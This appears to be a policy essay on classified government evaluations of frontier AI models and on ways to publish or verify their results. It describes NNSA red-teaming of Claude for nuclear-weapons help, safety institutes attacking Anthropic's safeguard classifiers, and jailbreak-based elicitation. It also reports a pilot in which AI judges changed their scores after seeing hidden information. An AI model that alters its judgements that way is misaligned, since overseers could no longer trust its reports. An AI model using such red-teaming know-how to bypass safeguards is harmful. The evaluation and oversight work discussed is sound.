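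Classified assessments can draw on intelligence about adversaries. A public laboratory can measure how well a model attacks a simulated network, but it has to guess what foreign hackers can do without the model, which an intelligence agency may know. DiMolfetta writes that current and former officials told the New York Times the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, partly to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Suppose the agency also knew that a foreign spy service already had a tool that breaks into a common router within an hour. A model that does the same in two hours would add little for that service, though it might help a criminal gang a lot. Such evidence helps show what a restriction would change and for whom.

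Classified assessments can also test a model on software flaws that only the government knows about. The model can't have seen these flaws in training, which was in doubt for Anthropic's comparison test. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) gives a further reason for secrecy: a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

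Such flaws have drawbacks as test questions, however. Testers have to run the model on machines they control, because typing the flaw into a company's service would reveal it. Users of the software also stay exposed until its maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. And an agency can probably spare only a few flaws for testing, so the score may be very imprecise. If a model exploited 7 flaws out of 10, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

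Nuclear weapons data is a special case because a statute restricts it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them is "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies it, even if no official has marked it. This makes it very hard for a private company to test a model properly. If a model gives a dimension for a bomb part, the company needs to know whether the number is right or made up. Only someone with access to the secret can tell, and confirming the number would reveal the secret.

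### The Energy Department's nuclear tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models since February or April 2024 (Anthropic has given both dates). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA specialists tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the results.

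Even the developer sees only part of the results. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance" and that Anthropic does not run its own tests for nuclear risk. The card's one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk gives no scores or threshold.

The same card gives much more detail about biology. In one trial, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon averaged 25% with basic internet resources and 63% when they also had Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided that anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that 5 times or more would be a significant added risk. Readers can check this reasoning, which nobody outside the government can do for the nuclear tests. The groups had only 8 to 10 people, and each average had a margin of 13 points. At the extremes of those margins,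 the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times, so the trial could not establish which side of either threshold the model was on. Anthropic itself concluded that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

The testing did lead to one detailed publication. After a year of attacking Claude models in a secure environment, NNSA staff wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier. Because Anthropic couldn't share users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share its secrets, they checked the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated these from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.

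In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, so roughly 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. In real use, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about Middle East news, which a later review step correctly identified as harmless.

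The published figures measure how well a filter recognises a worrying conversation, not whether Claude could give a bomb-maker useful help. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, said Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon was security theatre, and argued that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection may underrate what a model could assemble from public physics, but it raises a reasonable question, and the NNSA is one of the few bodies that could answer it. Publishing whether any tested model had produced accurate, non-public weapons information might settle much of the argument. There may be good reasons not to publish even that, because others would learn where to look if the answer were yes.

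### Why mistakes last longer in secret

Secret testing reduces the number of people who might notice an error, even when the testers are careful. If each qualified reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw in a test, ten readers working independently would find it about 40% of the time, and a hundred would find it more than 99% of the time. Colleagues in one agency aren't independent, since they share training, assumptions and a boss, so ten of them are probably less likely to find the flaw than ten outsiders.

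Hickok notes that many people with relevant skills will not be able to see classified assessments, including developers' staff who lack clearances and security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure. Staff cuts may also have reduced the number of skilled people who have access. CISA has lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and its director is one of the few people the NSA director has to consult.

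Choices about how to run a classified test are also harder to challenge, because only insiders know what they were. Brand and Lambert could dispute CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 because CAISI had listed its benchmarks and settings.

The NSA also has an interest in the outcome. DiMolfetta reported that its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." A lower threshold would bring more models into the early-access scheme and give the agency more tools for its own work. There is no public evidence that this interest has affected the threshold, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

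Officials who control a secret file can also publish the parts that support their decision and leave the rest classified. The best-documented example of this, and of several other ways secret technical judgements go wrong, long predates the current AI tests.

### The 2002 assessment of Iraqi weapons

In September 2002, as the United States moved towards war with Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. These estimates are the most authoritative joint judgements that US intelligence agencies produce. The agencies finished this one in about three weeks, and its classified text concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

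In July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that most of the estimate's key judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The dispute most like an AI evaluation was about aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, and the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they probably weren't and that ordinary artillery rockets were a likelier use. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department. The tubes turned out to be for rockets, but most agencies had sided with the CIA,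 partly because Army specialists wrongly advised that the tubes were poorly suited to that use.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories failed in another way. It rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the commission judged to be a fabricator. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the American analysts who relied on his reports could not question him. Some CIA officers came to doubt him, but the commission found that the agency's leaders did not pass these doubts on to policymakers. The Defense Intelligence Agency had marked another source for the laboratories as a fabricator in May 2002, but the estimate still used his reporting.

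Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions. The Senate committee put much of the blame on a shared presumption that Iraq had weapons programmes, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. It also found that analysts had not used the methods available to them for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the other side. A secret assessment can therefore be badly wrong even when the people who produce it act in good faith and several agencies endorse it.

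The public got an even less reliable version. In early October 2002 the CIA released an unclassified paper that left out many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that marked claims as opinions. Readers learned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that the Energy Department shared this view. The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

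Senior officials went further. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. The Energy Department disagreed, but its view was classified. The White House released the estimate's key judgements, including the dissents, in July 2003, four months after the invasion. In a 2008 report, the Senate committee found that leaders' statements about a nuclear programme had generally matched the agencies' estimates but had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed.

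### What intelligence agencies changed

The remedies included clearer statements of confidence, more prominent dissent and better summaries for wider audiences. The 2002 estimate had already listed its main conclusions under "high confidence" and included a long dissent from the State Department's bureau. Neither worked, because analysts had no demanding standard for using the confidence labels, and most readers either never saw the dissents or gave them little weight.

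In 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform law that required checks on the quality of analysis. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumption, consider alternative explanations and explain their uncertainty.

The standards distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a claim is true. In the current version, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and someone who has never seen it might both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first would have high confidence in that estimate and the second low confidence.

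For National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies that collect intelligence also have to submit formal reviews of the sources behind the critical judgements. These reviews are aimed at cases like Curveball. The key judgements at the front are supposed to include disagreements between agencies and the reasons for them.

To reach more readers, agencies write "tearlines", passages that give the substance of a secret report without the details that would expose its sources or methods. They also sometimes publish summaries, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did in August 2021 with a classified assessment of the origins of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured, with low confidence, natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency favoured, with moderate confidence, a laboratory-associated incident, and analysts at three others could not settle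 on either. Readers could tell from the summary that the question was open, but it did not name the agencies, which was also one of the faults of the 2002 paper.

An assessment of an AI model could take the same form, as in this invented example: "Model A would likely let a criminal group of average skill break into networks that the group cannot enter today. Confidence is low because only one team ran the test, and it had no comparison model. One agency disagrees because it got similar results from a free model." Readers would know far more about the case for a restriction than the public knew about Fable, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

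Directive 203 covers the NSA's intelligence analysis, but it is unclear whether the agency treats a benchmark result as analysis or as a technical measurement outside the directive. Its standards mainly help readers see how far they can rely on a judgement, and they can't make up for bad evidence.

### Internal review and the errors of public tests

Defenders of classified testing can reply that secret work also has reviewers, who see raw evidence that outsiders never will. The NSA employs some of the world's best specialists in software flaws, and several agencies with differing goals take part. The Iraq case offers some support for this view, because Energy Department experts working inside the classified system correctly assessed the tubes as early as 2001.

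Public tests also go wrong. The two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 didn't match, for example, and developers can train on public questions.

The NSA's benchmark results should also be easier to check than the Iraq estimate, much of which was inferred from fragments about a government that was hiding things. A benchmark is closer to a measurement, and a second cleared laboratory can repeat it. If the NSA reports that a model exploited 14 of 20 flaws, a mistake in that number should be fairly easy to find, provided somebody reruns the test.

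These are good arguments for trusting a classified score, but they are weaker for the judgements that turn a score into a restriction. Those judgements depend on whether a foreign service would use the model, what the service can already do, and how much the model would add. The agencies faced similar questions about Iraq. In both cases, the evidence is partial and the adversary conceals its abilities. Secret intelligence is most useful on these questions, but a shared assumption can also do the most damage on them.

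Internal review also has to be able to change the outcome, or at least reach the people who decide. The Energy Department's experts were right about the tubes well before the invasion, but it made little difference. They could at least record their view in a National Intelligence Estimate. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA director to consult other officials before making a determination, but it does not require anyone to write down their objections or show them to the department that imposes a restriction.

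## Which parts of an evaluation can be published safely

A report that contains working attack code also has parts that are of little use to a hacker, such as a date or the name of a laboratory. It makes sense to judge each part separately by asking who could misuse it, whether publishing it would spoil the test, and what a critic could check with it.

### A test report, part by part

| Part | Who could misuse it? | Would publishing it spoil the test? | What could a critic check? | Publish it? |
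|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Almost nobody, though rivals may learn of an unreleased model | No | Whether officials tested before they acted | Yes, after a delay if the model is unannounced |
| Who ran it | Spies looking for testers to target | No | The testers' skills and conflicts of interest | Yes, but not the names of junior staff |
| Risk category | Almost nobody | No | Whether the test fits the stated reason for a restriction | Yes |
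| Threshold | Developers who want to finish just below it | Partly | Whether officials moved the line after seeing the score | Usually |
| Comparison models | Almost nobody | No | Whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere | Yes |
| Aggregate scores with uncertainty | Attackers choosing a model, mainly if the scores show weak safeguards | No | How big the gap is and whether luck could explain it | Yes, with less detail on safeguards |
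| Test description | Developers who want to train for the test | Slightly | Whether the test measures the danger that officials cite | Yes, in general terms |
| Individual items | Attackers, if the items contain dangerous facts | Yes, if many come out | How hard the items are and whether the marking is right | One or two, redacted if necessary |
| Transcripts | Attackers, who could copy the successful steps | Yes, because they reveal the items | Whether the model cheated, refused or hit a technical fault | Short extracts |
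| Elicitation methods | Attackers who want to bypass safeguards | Rarely | Whether testers tried equally hard with every model | Tools, budgets and attempts, but not live jailbreaks |
| Working exploits | Any attacker, until someone fixes the flaw | Yes | Whether the attack works | Only after a fix, or if nobody uses the target |

The basic facts about an evaluation are easy to publish but don't prove much by themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several levels of disclosure for independent reviews of AI developers. At the lowest level, the public doesn't learn that a review happened. At the next, evaluators publish the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates. Readers then know that a review took place, but not what the evaluators found or whether the developer fixed any problems. For that, evaluators have to publish their findings, preferably with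 the developer's planned response. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not a review's existence, duration or outcome.

Scores are mostly harmless to publish, but detailed safeguard scores can help criminals choose a model. If a table showed that Model D refuses almost every request about explosives but answers 60% of requests about stolen credit cards, a fraudster would know which model to use. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, held back this kind of detail when it tested eight open-weight systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives each system an overall grade but reports results by type of hazard only for all eight combined. MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

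MLCommons expects to make one exception in future by publishing each system's results on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts advised that these would help the organisations that respond to it. It also adopted a rule to publish detailed results for individual systems only with margins of error. This seems wise, because a company named as the worst of eight deserves to know whether the ranking could be due to chance.

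Only some details of how testers elicited a model's capabilities are safe to publish. Critics can use the number of attempts, the token budget and the tools to check whether the testers treated every model alike, and attackers would learn almost nothing from these details. But elicitation can also involve jailbreaks, which attackers could copy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share", though it treats some research on assessing those capabilities as an area of mutual interest.

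### Sorting an invented evaluation

A government laboratory tests Model C on 60 hacking tasks. Each task uses a real flaw in software that controls water pumps. Manufacturers have fixed 48 of the flaws, and only the government knows about the other 12. The laboratory decided beforehand that a model would count as dangerous if it solved at least half the tasks. Model C solves 33. The best model that anyone can download solves 12 tasks with the same tools and the same eight hours per task.

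The laboratory could publish nearly all of this. It should leave out the 12 unfixed flaws, because hackers who know that such flaws exist will search harder for them. It could also write "industrial control software" instead of mentioning water pumps.

Critics could still use what remains to examine much of the case for the restriction. Model C solved 55% of the tasks, but with only 60 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 67%, so its true success rate might be below the 50% threshold. The downloadable model solved 20%, and that gap is much too large to be due to chance. A critic of the restriction would therefore do better to challenge the threshold than the comparison. For example, the critic could ask why the threshold is 50%, or whether the tasks resemble a real plant where engineers would notice the pumps behaving oddly.

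The transcripts and attack code for the 12 unfixed flaws have to stay secret until manufacturers learn about the flaws and their customers install the fixes. The code for the other 48 isn't safe to publish yet either, since a water company can take years to update its equipment. But the laboratory could publish one task that uses software nobody still runs, and drop it from future tests. Readers would see how hard the tasks are, and the laboratory would still have 59 private ones.

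Harmless facts can also combine into a harmful one. Suppose the test description names the four manufacturers whose software the laboratory used, and an appendix thanks the three that have now fixed every flaw. A hacker who compares the two lists can infer that the fourth manufacturer's pumps still have a serious flaw. Somebody therefore has to read the whole report, along with any earlier ones, before it is published. In this case the report can leave out the manufacturers' names, because critics don't need them.

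Removing the unfixed flaws from the public version makes the results harder to judge. The 12 secret tasks are the only ones that can't have been in Model C's training data, so a critic would want to know how it did on them. If it solved 33 of the 48 older tasks and none of the 12 secret ones, it may have been reproducing published attacks. The laboratory would have to show that breakdown to a reviewer with a security clearance.

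### How publication could help the wrong people

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. Attack code is a data hazard in his terms, because the details themselves create the risk. Merely reporting that an attack is possible can be an idea hazard, since a skilled reader may be able to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that was already public. Attackers have many options and limited time, so a government that announces its greatest weaknesses shortens their search.

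Hickok's worry that a public benchmark would reveal the government's blind spots also applies to published criteria. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls this the best available argument for keeping the White House's review framework unpublished, although the administration had not made that argument publicly.

The size of this risk depends on the adversary. A fraudster gains little from learning that nobody tested a model on forged invoices, because the fraudster can simply ask the model for one. If a high score triggers a restriction, a developer that wants to avoid the restriction gains much more. It could train its model to fail exactly the published tasks while keeping its other hacking skills, and the government might then clear a dangerous model. The government therefore has a very good reason to keep most test items private, but this risk does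 little to justify hiding the risk category or the comparison models.

Many of the details treated as secret are also already public. The text of Executive Order 14409 on the White House website shows that its classified tests cover hacking but not biology or chemistry, which is the programme's largest gap. Bostrom would reply that repeating a known fact can still draw attention to it. That is a serious concern for a vivid description of how to poison a reservoir, but much less so for a line that reads "risk category: cyber".

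Bostrom's paper lists harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so it isn't a general case for secrecy. He writes that the best response to a hazard is often no response, and that clumsy suppression tends to backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. An official who is hiding a mistake will give the public the same reason for refusing to publish as one who is protecting a source.

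### STREAM and what readers can catch

Reporting standards let evaluators publish a lot about a dangerous subject without publishing the dangerous parts. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for chemical and biological benchmark tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under its 28 criteria, a report should give the number of questions, how graders marked the answers, which version of the model was tested, the margin of error and a comparison with human experts. It should also explain which scores would be evidence that the model is or isn't dangerous, ideally using a threshold set before the test.

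The standard calls for at least one example question and answer from each test, and testers may black out the sensitive parts. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample that leaves out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see the kind of task and roughly how much text was removed. They also note that the question is about average in difficulty.

Some details are too dangerous to publish in any form, such as little-known facts about a specific pathogen or instructions for a critical step in an attack. Testers can leave these out without losing marks if they share them with an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. This works well for a company's tests but is harder when a government agency runs the test, because the agency then needs someone else to vouch for what it left out.

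In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to mark three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete description of what evidence would overturn its conclusions. Because the reports came out before STREAM and all three markers had helped to write it, the marks show gaps in reporting more than broken rules.

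Their case studies are better evidence for publication. In OpenAI's report, o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as an older model, o1, so o3 appeared to be no more dangerous. The report also disclosed that each question asked for a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The short note about the answer format lets readers see why the two results differ and reveals nothing about viruses.

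Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Even so, an official told that a model is about as good as an expert would make very different decisions from one told that it is better than the developer's last model.

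Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning. Reed and colleagues argued that a single example would have shown which, while preserving many of the benefits of a private test. Government reports have similar gaps. CAISI's report on its biology test of GLM-5.2, for instance, doesn't give the number of questions, which is a basic requirement of STREAM.

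McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A badly designed test can get full marks if the report describes it honestly. This limit is sensible because readers can spot the bad design from an honest description.

### What export rules publish

De Mooy points out that the US government has published the technical thresholds in its export rules for encryption and computing hardware for decades, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The encryption rules, for example, use key length, and the usual threshold for ordinary ciphers is 56 bits. A company can check the key length in its own design to know whether the rule applies.

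Companies can also design products to stay under a published limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then sold the A800 in China, which had the same processing power as its restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly. The department dropped the limit on data exchange a year later, which brought the A800 under the rule.

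Supporters of secrecy could fairly cite this case, since Nvidia could not have designed chips to fall below a limit it didn't know. But to comply with a secret limit, Nvidia would have had to ask permission for every chip. Publication also let everyone see the gap in the rule, which probably helped to get it fixed.

AI models have no equivalent of key length, because nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its specification. The usual substitute is the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53 and an earlier federal rule both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. This measure has the advantage that developers know it before they finish training. However, De Mooy warns that developers can structure their training to stay under a threshold, that better algorithms make any fixed threshold less meaningful, and that cheap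 extra training can change what a model can do. She therefore treats training computation as a way to decide which models need a closer look, not as a measure of danger.

The same approach would suit the NSA's tests. The government could publish a simple rule for which models it will examine, based on computing power or a public benchmark score, and keep the decisive test private. A developer would know to expect a review but couldn't train its model for the test. The NSA would still have to publish which kinds of ability count against a model, because otherwise the developer would know only that its model might fail.

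### California's rule on redactions

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It also sets out what a developer must do when it removes information from a public safety document.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (text from AGORA, 2025) allows a developer to make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

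This rule is useful because readers can see that something is missing and roughly why. A critic can ask about a note such as "We removed two pages that describe how to bypass our biology filter", but has nothing to ask about if the document skips the subject. Because of the five-year requirement, an investigator who later doubts the explanation should also have something to compare it with. METR's marked redactions in its report on the Hugging Face attack worked in a similar way, although no law required them.

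The rule has some large gaps. A developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can claim that the explanation itself is too sensitive. The redaction clause doesn't require anyone to check that claim before publication. Because the law asks only for summaries, a developer can also write a short one and have nothing to redact. A separate clause limits what a summary can leave out by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

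SB 53 also applies to developers, not federal agencies, so it gives the public no right to see the Commerce Department's evidence about Fable. Congress could similarly require federal agencies to describe each redaction, which would make it harder for them to withhold a whole report just because one page is classified.

### Two disclosures about weak cryptography

Two discoveries in 2026 show why the safety of publishing a working attack depends on who uses the target. In July, Anthropic published full details of an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms.

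A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a new American standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

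Anthropic published a full paper on a weakness in HAWK, with demonstration code, after telling HAWK's designers in June and sharing advance copies with the US government and industry. No products used HAWK, so criminals had no products to attack with the code. NIST runs its competition to find such flaws before anyone depends on a scheme. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledged the problem in a scheme that the university's staff had helped design.

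Anyone who doubts the attack can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls this kind of check "extremely easy". The post contrasts it with a second result that Anthropic released the same day, an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack is faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to run, so experts have to check the reasoning. Anthropic published a paper and a record of the model's thinking, but two of its own researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. Publishing everything therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check a result quickly.

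The December disclosure began on Wednesday the 2nd, when the NSA cited discoveries that AI companies had reported privately and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, since a weakness can be urgent for military networks and unimportant for online shoppers. But the public had no details that would have made this clear, and *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the messages as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government.

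Two days earlier, Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on the new quantum-resistant standards, and many people couldn't tell whether the NSA meant that one. On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's, "new" and "valid", and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

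The British confirmation makes it much less likely that the announcement was a mistake or a publicity stunt. But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and Martin's report doesn't explain how the agency checked it. The severity is also hard to judge from the agency's response, because the NCSC called for "urgent action" on the move to new cryptography but kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems.

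Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the findings do not affect the new quantum-resistant standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. Because such a move is expensive, the plan is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously.

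Full publication would have been reckless here, because banks and governments use the affected algorithms today and can't replace them in a week. Even naming the algorithms might have given a large advantage to a rival with a strong model. Mythos Preview found the HAWK attack in only 60 hours, without knowing beforehand that one existed. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. The vaguer announcement carries some of the same risk, since every well-funded intelligence service now knows there is something to look for.

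The companies could withhold the algorithms' names and still give a useful warning, because organisations should move to the new standards whichever algorithm is weak. But a hospital with a small budget can't learn from the statement which of its systems to replace first. If the remedy had been to switch off one particular algorithm, the companies and the government would have had to name it.

The lack of detail also did harm in the meantime. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Some of this was probably avoidable. By Saturday the public knew that the discovery had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier paper and that British officials did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Neither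 fact would help an attacker find the weakness, so the NSA could probably have included both in its first announcement.

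## Ways to check a secret test without releasing it

Even an agency that publishes everything it safely can will withhold some questions, transcripts and attack code. Several methods let someone confirm, without making that material public, that the agency ran the test it described on the model it named and reported the result correctly. The simplest methods need only a second laboratory or a reviewer with a security clearance, while the newest depend on special chips or recent mathematics.

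Suppose a government agency gives Model E 300 secret questions about hacking. The agency treats any model that answers at least half correctly as dangerous. Model E gets 162 right, or 54%, so the agency restricts it.

### Repetition by a second laboratory

The most familiar check is to have another laboratory repeat the test. The agency hands over the questions, marking rules, tools and computing budget, and the second laboratory tests the same version of the model, ideally without knowing the first score. For a classified test, the second laboratory must have staff with clearances or belong to an allied government.

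Two laboratories that run the same test honestly will rarely get identical scores. With 300 questions, chance alone would seldom put the scores more than about 8 percentage points apart, so a second score of 40% would mean that the laboratories had done something differently. With only 20 questions, the gap could reach about 30 points, and a rerun would catch only large errors.

A rerun can expose faulty software, careless marking and invented results, but it repeats any flaw in the questions. If the answer key is wrong for 40 of the 300 questions, both laboratories will mark those 40 wrongly. The second laboratory can write its own questions, but then a lower score may only mean the new questions are harder. If there is time, it is better to do both.

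Governments already have some practice at this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave both institutes several versions of the classifiers that protect its models. Both institutes attacked the classifiers, and their testers found a range of vulnerabilities. The two institutes also assessed Kimi K3 together. Allies can share this kind of secret too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the December cryptography finding after learning of it through classified channels.

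Agreement between two agencies is weak evidence if the second only reads the first one's report. Most American agencies endorsed the CIA's view of the Iraqi aluminium tubes, which was wrong. An ally that relies on the first agency for intelligence may also be slow to contradict it.

### Sealing the test before running it

A sealed commitment lets an agency prove later that it did not move the threshold after seeing the score. It works in four steps:

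1. Before testing, the agency writes a file containing the questions, the threshold, the scoring rule and the number of attempts allowed, and adds a long random string.
2. It puts the file through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code with the date. The code acts as the file's fingerprint.
3. It runs the test.
4. A cleared reviewer later receives the file, runs the same program and checks that the code matches.

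Changing "50%" to "55%" in the file would have produced a completely different code. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs: hiding, which means the code reveals nothing about the file, and binding, which means nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches the same code.

The random string keeps people from working out the file's contents by guessing. Without it, anyone could crack a file that said only "threshold: 50%" by computing the codes for all the whole percentages from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. With the string, an agency could in principle publish the code for a classified file without revealing anything about its contents.

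A commitment proves only that the file existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. A dishonest agency could seal five files with five different thresholds and later open the one that suits it. Numbering every commitment in a public log and letting the reviewer open all of them would address this. The agency could also run the test before sealing the file. That is hard to rule out for a model that anyone can download, but for an unreleased model the agency can publish the commitment before the developer hands the model over.

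Developers can seal their models in the same way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* uses the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and then serves its customers another. If the company has published a fingerprint of the audited model, customers can check the served model against it. In a government test, the developer should commit to a model before seeing the questions. In the workflow that the paper describes, the company sees the audit questions first, which would leave it free to tune a model to them.

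*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments to benchmark scores on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. In its small pilot, AI models acting as judges changed some of their scores after seeing information that was initially hidden from them. An agency that uses AI judges to score open-ended answers should therefore state in the sealed file what information the judges may see.

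An agency can make a commitment in minutes at almost no cost. It works like registering a trial's plan in advance, as Hong and colleagues did for their biology trial, except that the plan can stay secret.

### Random audits by a cleared reviewer

A reviewer with a clearance may not have time to check 300 long transcripts, but can learn a lot from a random sample. The agency seals all of its transcripts and marks before anyone draws the sample, and the reviewer then marks the sampled transcripts from scratch.

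If the agency scored 30 of the 300 items wrongly, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 3.6% of the time. The chance that the first item drawn was scored correctly is 270/300. If it was, the chance for the second is 269/299, and so on for 30 draws. The product of these chances is about 0.036.

Small numbers of errors are harder to find. If only 3 items were wrong, the same 30-item sample would miss them all 73% of the time. Usually this doesn't matter, because 3 errors change the score by one percentage point. But Model E was only 12 correct answers above the threshold, so if 13 items had been wrongly marked as correct, its true score would be below it. A 30-item sample would miss all 13 about a quarter of the time, and the reviewer would have to check 61 items to bring that below 5%. The

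size of the audit should therefore depend on how close the score is to the threshold.

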